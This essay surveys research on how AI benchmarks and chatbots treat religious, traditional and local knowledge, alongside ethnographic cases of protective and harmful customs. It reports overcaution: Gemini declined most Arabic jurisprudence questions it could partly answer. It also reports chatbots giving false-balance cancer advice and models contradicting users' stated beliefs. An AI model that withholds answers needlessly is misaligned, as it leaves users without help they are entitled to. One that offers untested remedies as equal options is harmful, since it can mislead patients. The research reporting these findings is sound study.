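The format excludes less than this example suggests. A question about which people lived in the area before the Spanish arrived could also have a short, checkable answer, if historians agree on one. Part of the narrowness therefore comes from who wrote the questions, and OpenAI could reduce it by recruiting more varied contributors under the same rules. But the rules do exclude disputed histories and make it hard to include those that survive only by word of mouth.

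### Translated exams and popular votes

A translated test still covers the subject matter of the original. Global-MMLU is a multilingual version of a widely used exam-style test. *Whose Facts Count?* reports that the developers of Global-MMLU found that 28 percent of its questions need culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9 percent of the geographic ones concern North America or Europe. A high score in Hindi is therefore weak evidence that a model knows much about India. The ranking of models also changed when the developers looked at the culturally sensitive questions separately, so the model with the best overall score might not be the best one for those questions.

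Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes, without an answer key. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A model loses votes for an error only if voters notice it, so the ranking depends on what voters know.

The auditors sampled 600 conversations from a collection published in 2023. English was the language of 76.3 percent of the conversations, but of only an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8 percent of the conversations, compared with 19.4 percent of users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each. Explaining a Hindi proverb wrongly in Hindi would therefore hardly have affected a model's ranking.

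The language mix may have changed since 2023, and the estimates for internet users are rough. The sample is good evidence of which languages people used on the site at the time, but an English prompt can come from Lagos or Delhi, so it is weaker evidence of whose culture the votes reflected.

### How far can the audit be trusted?

The auditors' counts of questions and languages hold even if their wider argument is wrong, but their "deficit" scores are much less secure. They rated every SimpleQA question from 0 to 2 on each of six faults, such as a Western point of reference, reliance on English sources and the exclusion of oral knowledge. They built this rubric to find such faults and first applied it automatically. The average total was 1.78 out of 12. Every question got 1 point for reliance on English sources, so the other five faults together averaged only 0.78 out of 10.

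The constant point is itself doubtful. The audit's abstract says every question requires English-language archives, but in the rubric a score of 1 means that "alternatives exist", and only a 2 means that nothing else could supply the answer. The score also doesn't measure much, because all 600 Arena prompts got exactly 1 point, including the 142 that were not in English.

Other scores have similar problems. OpenAI required every SimpleQA question to have a single correct answer, but the automatic method detected that assumption in only 24 percent of them. When two people scored 52 questions by hand, their agreement on two of the six faults was worse than chance, even after they discussed their differences.

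The rubric can also penalize the coverage that the auditors want. A question about the year a future president of Pakistan became speaker of the National Assembly received a 7, one of the worst scores. Adding more questions like it would raise both the Global South's share of the test and the test's deficit score.

### Can a test do without a single answer?

As an alternative, the auditors wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions, non-Western science and contested knowledge. These averaged 0.64 on the rubric, which is unsurprising because the same team wrote the rubric. The auditors also note that the answers can be checked against published archives of cultural knowledge, so the questions still depend on records, though they accept a wider range of them.

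A test of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, seems to need settled answers, because a grader can recognize an invented answer only by comparing it with one. If a model gives the wrong year for the founding of Sonsón, a grader can catch the error with an answer key. If a test accepted every account of the town's origins, a model that invented a local legend would score as well as one that retold a real legend. For people in Sonsón, a convincing fake could be worse than a test that didn't ask about the town.

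*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) offers a possible compromise, in which graders would start with a set of valid answers and measure how much of it a model covers. When the team asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

For Sonsón, the set might contain five well-attested accounts of how the town began. A model that gave two of them would have 40 percent coverage. A model that gave four of them and six made-up ones would have 80 percent coverage, even though only four of its ten answers were valid. A test would therefore have to report both coverage and the share of answers that are valid.

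Someone would also have to decide which accounts belong in the set. Kirsten and colleagues use an outside standard for this, which for the physicists was a Wikipedia page.

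## How do models treat religious, traditional and local knowledge?

A model can dismiss, misreport or leave out what a tradition holds, or it can make the opposite mistake and present untested claims as equal to tested ones. Researchers have found both faults, and the same model can have both.

### Scientists, spiritual leaders and mysteries

Most people cannot check for themselves whether germs cause fevers or the dead linger near a burial ground, so they rely on what others tell them. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, ran three studies of how six models weigh such testimony. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

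The first study used statements that sound profound but mean nothing, such as "It is in refining that we are guided." In an earlier experiment, people in 24 countries had rated the credibility of these statements from 1 to 7, with each attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. A sample of 301 of these people gave the physicist an average of 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Guan had the models do the same task twice, once as themselves and once as the people in the sample. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve combinations and rated the two speakers equally in the other two.

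Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics ("It is in quantizing that we are constrained"). The spiritual leader's ratings fell in all twelve combinations, and the physicist was rated higher in ten. All the statements were empty, so neither speaker deserved high ratings. The models seem to have given higher ratings when the vocabulary matched the speaker, though two statements of each kind are too few to show how general this is.

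In the second study, people had rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief of their own. They then imagined asking a trusted expert, who shared the belief, how it works. The expert answered either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery." These are the changes in confidence on a seven-point scale, for the people and for models told to answer as those people:

| Belief and answer | People | Range of the six models |
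|---|---|---|
| Religious, "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious, "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific, "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific, "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

The models were roughly right about science, but they portrayed believers as almost untroubled by a mystery, whereas the real participants, largely Christian Americans, lost confidence. A researcher who used these models to stand in for religious people would overestimate how firmly such people hold their beliefs. But when the models answered for themselves, they rated the religious beliefs between 2.1 and 3.4 on average and the scientific ones between 5.5 and 6.1.

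### A forecaster in a village with spirits

The third study is set in Harrow, an invented village on a river. Each week, two men, Oren and Teo, answer yes-or-no questions about what the river will do, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross. In a 20-week log, one man was right 18 times and the other was right 10 times, no better than tossing a coin.

One of the two then explains an event in the village. Each of eight events has a natural explanation and a spiritual one. A summer fever, for instance, starts in the goat pens, or the spirits of the burial ground send it. The models never learn the true cause. They give the probability, from 0 to 100, that an explanation is true, and Guan calculates

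effect of the record = probability if the better forecaster says it − probability if the worse one does

The last column of this table shows the probability of the spiritual explanations when nobody endorsed them:

| Model | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | New river forecast | Spiritual cause, no endorser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 29.8 | 3.7 |
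| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 37.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.3 |

In five models, the better record added 18 to 30 points on natural causes but less than 6 on spiritual causes. Llama used the record almost only for new river forecasts.

One explanation for the small effect on spiritual causes is that the model's prior for them was so low that no village forecaster could raise it much. Such a low prior would be justified if spirits don't exist. The other explanation is that the model gives the evidence no weight, however good it is.

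Suppose the better record triples the odds that the man's claim is true, and the worse record leaves them unchanged. A claim that starts at 40 percent (odds of 2 to 3) would rise to 67 percent (6 to 3), a gain of 27 points. A claim that starts at 5 percent (1 to 19) would rise to 14 percent (3 to 19), a gain of 9 points. A low starting probability would therefore explain most of the difference between natural and spiritual causes, but not all of it, because Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 started near 5 percent and gained less than 4 points.

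Guan also raised the prior directly. The models answered as lifelong residents of Harrow, where everyone knows that the river, the mill and the burial ground have spirits:

| Model | Spiritual cause, no endorser | Effect on natural causes | Effect on spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
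| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The low prior seems to explain all of Qwen's result, since the record counted fully for spiritual causes once they were plausible. The record still counted for little with Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

This could still be good judgment, because a man can know a river well and know nothing about spirits, though it is not obvious that he would know about goat pens either. But in another version, the better forecaster said that the river spirit shows him what will happen. To a resident who takes the spirit for granted, 18 correct forecasts are some evidence that he hears from it. Sonnet's answers followed this logic. The record's effect on spiritual causes was 20.8 points in this version, compared with 2.0 when he said that he read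 a marked post in the water. For Haiku, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the effect was −1.1, 6.2 and −4.7 points, which comes closest to a refusal to count the record as evidence. These figures are rough because they rest on eight pairs of claims and a single response to each prompt.

Crediting the spirit also cost the forecaster trust about *natural* causes. In the original version, without the role of resident, his record was worth 5 to 18 points less in every model when he mentioned the spirit than when he mentioned the post. The models may have been wary of any method that nobody can check, or they may have penalized the spirit itself. To find out, Guan had him credit an intuitive sense of the river, which is natural but just as hard to check. These are the effects of the record on natural causes:

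| Model | Marked post | Intuition | River spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 5.2 |

Haiku and Qwen marked the man down at least as much for crediting intuition as for crediting the spirit, so ordinary caution can explain their answers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek took off over 10 points more for the spirit than for intuition. Part of that penalty is defensible, since a man who misunderstands his own success may misjudge other causes too. But his forecasts were equally accurate in every version, and GPT-5 penalized him so heavily that it gave his claims less weight than those of the man who was right half the time.

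A model that reasoned this way outside the experiment could discount a fisherman's warning about silt because he thanks a spirit for his catch. Guan tested only numerical ratings, so we don't know whether models do this in conversation. The models also don't follow a consistent rule. DeepSeek gave the river record almost no weight when judging claims about Harrow's spirits in any version, yet the same record raised the probability it gave to real-world religious claims, such as that God answers prayer, by 31.5 points.

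### Does safety training play a part?

Guan suggests two reasons why models separate the spiritual so sharply from the natural. People writing about religion often accept mystery as an answer, and models may copy this from their training text. Post-training may also teach models to handle faith as a special topic. The studies can't separate these two effects, but the pattern in the second study appeared in models from five developers, so it doesn't depend on one company's choices.

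In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how post-training affects models' endorsement of supernatural beliefs. They changed the internal activity of three small models while the models answered questions about belief. Reducing the influence of safety training raised average endorsement of 13 supernatural beliefs from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the models toward describing themselves as conscious raised it to 2.11.

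The changes also brought answers on religion closer to those in the American General Social Survey. Asked whether there is life after death, on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the ordinary models averaged −0.73 and the survey's respondents averaged +0.61. Reducing the influence of safety training raised the models' average to −0.07, and the consciousness steering raised it to +0.53.

Safety training probably makes some models' answers less religious, though nobody seems to have intended this. The steered models became more like people in some ways, but they rated the minds of technological objects at 6.82 out of 10, while people rated them at 1.86. The models are also small and old, and the human comparison data is American, so the result may not hold for current models or for believers elsewhere.

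### Religion in everyday advice

Users ask models how to forgive someone or save a marriage, questions many people would take to a priest, a rabbi or an imam. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions of this kind, none of which mentions religion, to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another model classified about 8 percent of the answers as referring to a religion, religious practice or religious leader.

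That figure is lower than it would be for everyday ethical questions in general. The team began with 343 questions and asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. It then kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. The full set gives a better indication. The correlation between expectations and answers there was 0.26, so models were only slightly more likely to bring up religion where people expected it.

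It is harder to say whether models should mention religion more often. The average rating was close to "maybe", and the survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who might know each other's faith, whereas a chatbot usually doesn't know its user's. The check for religious references may also have missed some. The team's example of an answer without religion, from GPT-5.4, suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", who arguably counts as a religious leader.

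Wingate and colleagues also argue that models treat religion as a philosophical topic and neglect it as a source of help in daily life. Their evidence is unclear, because the results section lists grief among the subjects where models mentioned religion most, but the discussion lists it among those where they mentioned it least. One of their suggestions is that the model could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, instead of guessing.

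### Answering from inside a tradition

When a user asks what a tradition teaches, a model has to describe it correctly, including its disagreements. Sunni Islam, for example, has four main schools of law. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools approve of holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not, so a single "Islamic" answer would be wrong for many of the people who ask.

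For *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage, and asked six models in English and Arabic for the ruling of each school of Islamic law. GPT-4o, the best of the six, gave fully correct answers to 46 percent of the English questions. It did best on the Hanafi school (56 percent) and worst on the Maliki (37 percent). Atif and colleagues suspect that the web holds more Hanafi material.

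In Arabic, GPT-4o was fully correct only 28 percent of the time. Most of the answers that were no longer fully correct were still partly correct, and completely wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 percent. GPT-4o also drafted the questions and graded the answers, which may have favored it, although people checked its drafts and a sample of its grades.

The team told three of the models to answer "I don't know" if they had any doubt about a ruling. GPT-4o never did so in English, and it got about 45 percent of the answers wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 percent of the Arabic questions and gave almost no wrong answers. Without the instruction, 77 percent of its Arabic answers had been at least partly correct, so it probably withheld many that would have helped. A stronger instruction led GPT-4o to decline 38 percent of the Arabic questions, but it still got 30 percent wrong. These tests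 used only 48 questions per language, and newer models may do better.

Tibetan medicine traces illness to an imbalance of three humors, but a model can replace its teachings with those of a better-documented system. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,719 questions in Tibetan about 467 diseases, and 3,289 of the questions are multiple-choice. Each of these has one answer that is correct in Tibetan medicine, one that misapplies Tibetan concepts, one from Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine, the scientific medicine taught in most medical schools. Physicians from each field supplied the wrong answers.

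Of six models, Qwen3.5-397B scored highest, at 60.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest, at 40.6 percent. Guessing would score 25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the errors consistently drift toward outside systems, which they measure with

drift = log[(Chinese-medicine errors + biomedical errors) / errors within Tibetan medicine]

The paper treats any score above zero as drift, and every model scored above 0.48. But two of the three wrong options come from outside systems, so a model choosing among them at random would score log 2, which is 0.69 if the measure uses the natural logarithm, as such measures usually do. The highest score, Claude's 0.91, means that about 71 percent of its errors came from outside systems, compared with 67 percent for random errors. The lowest scores are below the random level. The measure therefore gives little support to the claim of general drift.

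Outside errors came more often from biomedicine in Claude and GPT-5.4, and more often from Chinese medicine in GLM-4.7, DeepSeek and Gemini. Most of these imbalances were modest. About 54 percent of Claude's outside errors were biomedical, while GLM had the strongest imbalance of any model, with about 63 percent from Chinese medicine. Gemini's tendency toward Chinese medicine shows that the imbalance does not simply follow the developer's country.

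A follow-up test provides better evidence. For treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly, Zhang and colleagues offered it three treatments for the same disease, each valid in its own medical system. Four models kept the Tibetan answer 72 to 85 percent of the time, Claude about 58 percent and DeepSeek 50 percent. The researchers expected nearly 100 percent, which is too strict because some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Given Claude's overall accuracy, guesses could account for about half of its correct answers.

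The team then replaced the outside treatment each model favored with one that was wrong even in its own medical system. DeepSeek still chose the wrong Chinese-medicine treatment 40.5 percent of the time and the Tibetan treatment only 24 percent. The other five models chose the wrong outside treatment less than 12 percent of the time. DeepSeek therefore shows a strong preference for Chinese medicine, at least with questions in Tibetan, but the others show a much weaker one.

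### Knowing a custom and using it

A model may describe a custom correctly when asked about it but overlook it when giving advice. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Nunchi-Bench*, tested this with 31 Korean superstitions. One is that eating seaweed soup on the day of an exam brings failure, because seaweed is slippery. One question is simply what the superstition is. In another, a user asks whether to cook seaweed soup for a roommate who loves it and has an exam that day.

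Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 30 of the 31 factual questions correctly in English. On the advice questions, an answer earned two points for raising the right superstition, one for mentioning cultural differences in general, and minus one for getting the superstition wrong. These are Gemini's scores out of a possible 184:

| Language of the question | Nobody identified as Korean | Friend or relative identified as Korean |
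|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 92 |
| Korean | 48 | 63 |

Saying that the roommate was Korean helped more than asking in Korean. The low score of 22 is hardly a fault, because a model has no reason to mention Korean superstitions to an English speaker whose roommate could be from anywhere. The score of 92 is better evidence of a weakness, because the model had the cue and still earned only half the points. Most of the twelve models tested also knew that Koreans call apples eaten in the evening poison, whether jokingly or seriously, but none raised this adequately when asked about serving apples to Korean relatives at night.

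A model scores points for mentioning a superstition, but the scoring doesn't measure how many Koreans care about it. Kim and Lee chose superstitions that young Koreans recognized, and many people recognize beliefs they don't share. Their example of a good answer says that "some Koreans" avoid the soup, which tells the user what she needs to know without claiming that the soup affects exam results. TruthfulQA's reference answers to such questions mostly say that nothing happens, which wouldn't tell her about the belief.

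*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, by Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), reports a similar gap in seven small models. The models averaged 77 percent on factual questions about Iran and 55 percent on questions that required applying a custom to a situation. The factual questions also cover history and geography, so the gap between the scores is only a rough measure.

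The same team paired scenarios that follow a custom with scenarios that break it. Six of the seven models accepted far too many of the violations. One accepted both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. The exception was Llama 3.1-8B, which rejected 73 percent of the violations and accepted 63 percent of the proper behavior. Dorna2, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text, rejected 30 percent and accepted 91 percent. The average of the two rates is 68 percent for Llama and about 60 percent for Dorna2, compared with 50 percent for a model that always answers "yes". The extra Persian training therefore made the model somewhat worse at telling proper behavior from violations, and much more likely to accept both.

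### Can a model acknowledge a belief that is false?

A model has to recognize that a person holds a belief before it can discuss that belief with them. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The answer is yes whether or not *p* is true. If the farmer who thinks new seed poisons the soil asked whether she believes this, a model could tell her the seed is harmless, but it should not tell her she doesn't believe it.

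Models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o answered 98.2 percent of questions about a user's belief correctly when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

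The models could handle the idea of a false belief, since they answered questions about other people's beliefs well. When asked what a third person such as Mary believes, newer models lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy if her belief was false. A nurse who asks about a patient's belief in the evil eye would therefore probably get a sensible answer, but a patient who tells the model about the same belief might be corrected.

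*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) extended the test to nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" or "I suppose", and found that the weakness was much smaller or disappeared with some wordings. It looks more like a tendency to correct users when they use certain phrases than a general inability to tell belief from fact. This tendency is often useful, since a user who states a false belief may well want to know that it is false.

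### When openness becomes false balance

The opposite mistake is treating an untested claim as if it had been tested, which in medicine can do more harm than leaving a tradition out. This could affect many people, since OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

In a 2026 BMJ Open study, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, looking in particular for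 false balance, in which a chatbot presents scientific and unscientific claims as equals regardless of the evidence.

Tiller and colleagues judged 49.6 percent of the chatbots' answers problematic (30 percent somewhat and 19.6 percent highly), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, perhaps because a model asked for a list tends to fill it. When asked for options better than chemotherapy, the chatbots often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and special diets, which the researchers cite as an example of false balance. A cancer patient could read such a list as a set of alternatives to chemotherapy.

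The chatbots also answered in a confident tone, with few caveats. They declined only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, one to a question about anabolic steroids and the other to a question about alternative cancer treatments.

The 49.6 percent figure covers every kind of problem, including plain errors and missing information, so it doesn't show how common false balance is. It also overstates how often an ordinary user would get a problematic answer, because the team designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. The answers date from February 2025, and some newer chatbots seem more accurate. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained something inaccurate or misleading. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5, and none of the 44 was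 potentially harmful. But few people promote miracle cures for that injury, so the result is weak evidence of how chatbots now answer someone looking for an alternative to chemotherapy.

Efforts to stop models from leaving out religious and traditional beliefs can lead them to present those beliefs as alternatives to scientific findings. Wingate and colleagues criticize GPT-5.4 for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation narratives. A model could mention them as something many people believe, if the user seems interested. But offering them as a rival estimate of the universe's age would repeat the mistake of the chatbots that listed herbs beside chemotherapy.

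The distinction between explaining a belief and endorsing it is easier to keep when the question is about the belief. In an example from Sakhaeirad and colleagues, an Iranian mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, and the model has to explain why. The right answer is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food, which people avoid when they have a cold. This fully answers the question without endorsing the belief. If the son asked whether melon would make him sicker, the same explanation would not be enough, because he would also need to know that modern medicine has no evidence for the belief.

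## How can an informed difference be told from a mistake?

Long before language models existed, outsiders ignored or dismissed some customs that turned out to prevent disease, and scholars defended others that did serious harm. What happens when people abandon a custom, and what they choose once both sides know the same facts, are better evidence of which kind it is. A custom's age and the reasons people give for it are not reliable guides.

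### Customs that prevented disease

Bitter cassava, a starchy root, contains compounds that release cyanide when people eat it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints an account by Joseph Henrich, who helped coin the term WEIRD, of how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fiber and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest for two days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

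Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause goiter, paralysis of the legs and other damage after years of eating. A mother who skipped the later steps would have more time for her children and notice nothing wrong for a long while, so those steps can look unnecessary. Henrich concludes that people kept them by trusting their elders, since no individual could easily work out what they were for.

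Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler motive. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research, whether the two-day wait affects the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavor and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. The women may have had a good reason to wait, although they could have acquired the taste from the custom. But an observer who heard only that reason might conclude that a hungry family could safely skip the wait.

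According to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, women in the Kahemba area of the Democratic Republic of Congo are supposed to soak cassava for three to four nights, but they often take shortcuts during droughts or when trade is brisk. In some villages, up to 20 percent of people reportedly have konzo, a sudden and irreversible paralysis of the legs. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) attributes the disease to poorly processed cassava combined with too little protein, so the shortcuts are only part of the cause. A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, raises the possibility that the Tukanoans of the Amazon have evolved a better ability to clear cyanide from the body.

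Native American cooks treated maize with lime, lye or ash. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, cite research showing that this frees niacin, a vitamin otherwise unavailable from maize. European farmers adopted the crop without the treatment. People in Europe and North America who depended on maize then got pellagra, a niacin deficiency that causes diarrhea, skin inflammation, dementia and death, as the Southern Foodways Alliance's *Malnourished* recounts. Native American cooks did many of the steps outdoors, where Europeans could have watched. The Southern Foodways Alliance claims that writing down the instructions could have prevented two centuries of suffering. That seems optimistic, because a farmer who had the recipe but didn't know why it included lime could still have left it out.

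Henrich and Henrich found that pregnant women on Yasawa Island in Fiji give up some of the villagers' most prized seafood. Over 87 percent of the women interviewed listed moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle as forbidden in pregnancy. All of these can be toxic, and the most common kind of fish poisoning, ciguatera, can harm a fetus and reach an infant through breast milk. On the island, 58 percent of adults reported having had fish poisoning at least once.

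Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women to recall when they had had fish poisoning. The yearly chance of poisoning was 7.0 percent ordinarily, 4.3 percent during pregnancy (a 39 percent reduction) and 2.7 percent while breastfeeding (a 61 percent reduction). The paper's summary gives a smaller reduction for pregnancy, 30 percent, which fits the last 28 weeks. This is probably the fairer estimate, because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first months. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something other than the taboos could have caused the reductions. Nearly every woman observed the taboos, so there was no comparison group.

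Some of the women's other taboos seem to be mistakes. About 19 percent avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. These women also agreed with the majority about other foods less often than the rest did (87 percent of the time versus 93 percent). Henrich and Henrich suspect that they had received unclear advice and generalized from moray eels. One tradition can contain both protective rules and errors, and here the protective rules were the ones nearly everyone agreed on.

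### Why asking for reasons is a poor test

A Tukanoan woman could not have explained her bread-making in terms of cyanide, and no cook could have mentioned niacin before scientists linked it to pellagra in the 20th century. The Fijian women came closer to explaining their taboos. According to the study's *Electronic Supplementary Information* (2010), they agreed that the forbidden animals would harm the baby but disagreed about how, and they did not count sharks or turtles as poisonous. Most had learned the taboos from relatives and respected older women, and fewer than 5 percent mentioned learning any from experience.

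A practice can be useful even when the reason given for it is false. Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, sharp-toothed fish during pregnancy because they believe the spirits protecting aquatic animals would make them ill. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* points out that predatory fish accumulate more pesticides and heavy metals. Avoiding these fish may therefore be sensible now, although modern pesticides can't explain how an old taboo began.

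The Naskapi, caribou hunters in Canada, chose where to hunt by heating a caribou's shoulder blade and reading the cracks as a map. Henrich suggests this worked because the cracks were random. Hunters who kept returning to places where they had succeeded would have taught the caribou to avoid those places. If he is right, a hunter who learned that the cracks didn't show where the caribou were might have given up a good method. The explanation is speculative, since Henrich doesn't compare hunts with and without the bone.

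These cases are hard to call informed differences, because nobody involved could have stated the relevant facts. But a Fijian woman did know that respected older women followed the taboos and had raised healthy children. An outsider who sees only that she refuses a good meal doesn't have that evidence.

### Customs that do harm

Such cases don't make every old custom wise, as the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) and again in *Traditional Beliefs and Practices* (2000). He argues that customs often last because they work just well enough that nobody sees a need to change them. Some damage, such as soil erosion, builds up too slowly for people to notice in time. A custom can also benefit some members of a society while harming others.

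One of Edgerton's examples is the Navajo belief in witches. Two anthropologists who studied it acknowledged that it caused fear and violence and made innocent people suffer. They still defended it because it let people direct their hostility at witches instead of friends and relatives, which they thought held the society together. Edgerton objects that they never asked why the Navajo needed witches for this when other societies had managed with less suffering. His objection is a good one because almost any harmful custom has some benefit.

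Another example is the Xhosa of southern Africa, who in 1856 and 1857 followed prophecies to kill all their cattle and plant no crops. They expected a new age of plenty, but many starved. This shows how much harm a false belief can do, but it is weak evidence against tradition because the prophecy was new. The Xhosa were also in a desperate position, with a lung disease already killing their herds.

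Edgerton admits that nobody knows how common harmful customs are. Only a handful of the ethnographies he sampled analyzed the harm done by any custom, so the lack of reported harm is not evidence that there was little harm. He makes a strong case against assuming that a custom is useful, but it doesn't justify assuming the opposite.

Food taboos in pregnancy can be harmful or protective, so it isn't safe to assume either that an unfamiliar practice is informed or that it is a mistake. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which women gave up milk, eggs and fruit, and evidence that such taboos contribute to undernutrition in mothers and fetuses. In Fiji, a food taboo in pregnancy probably protected mothers and fetuses. An observer has to know which foods are forbidden, what they contain locally and what the women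 eat instead to tell whether a taboo is harmful or protective.

### Three philosophers' advice

Peter Winch, a British philosopher, thought observers often misunderstand what a practice is for. His main example was the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described in 1937. To find out whether a neighbor had bewitched them, the Azande gave poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer. They also believed that witchcraft was inherited. This seemed to imply that if one person was proven to be a witch, a whole line of relatives were witches too, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion.

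In a 1964 essay, Winch denied that this was a failure of reasoning. According to *Synopsis of Winch*, he thought the Azande were not trying to build a scientific theory, so it was the European who pressed their ideas into a contradiction who misunderstood. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) cautions that Winch was not criticizing Evans-Pritchard merely for disagreeing with the Azande about witches.

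Winch advises learning what people are doing before applying a standard to it. This works well for the Japanese chopsticks taboo, which people can follow simply as good manners, but badly when people rely on a practice to establish facts. If the chicken's death identifies a man as a witch, it matters to him whether he actually did anything. A later paper, also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, makes the broader objection that a practice may not be immune to outside criticism just because it has its own standards of reason.

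The American philosopher Donald Davidson approached the problem through translation. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines a friend who looks at a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, a similar boat. If the friend has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently and has not mistaken the boat. Davidson's principle of charity extends this to everything people say. We can work out what they mean only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our standards.

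The principle of charity means suspecting a mistranslation before concluding that the person is wrong. An outsider who hears an Iranian mother call melon a "cold" food might wrongly assume that she means its temperature. But the principle applies to a person's beliefs as a whole and cannot establish whether any particular belief is true. It can also lead observers to attribute their own reasons to other people. A charitable scientist might assume that Fijian women avoid shark because they believe it is poisonous, but the women don't believe this.

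The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, illustrate it with Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discolored, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply. Officials dismissed the complaints until researchers found high levels of lead. Kay and colleagues warn that language models can learn such prejudices from their training text, and that users may trust a model over people with direct experience.

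Fricker's account suggests asking whether the same report would be credible from someone else. Researchers can test a model this way by changing only the speaker, as Guan did with physicists and spiritual leaders. Listening to people can also reveal reasons an outsider might not guess. The villagers in *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* grew bitter cassava almost exclusively because thieves often took the sweet kind.

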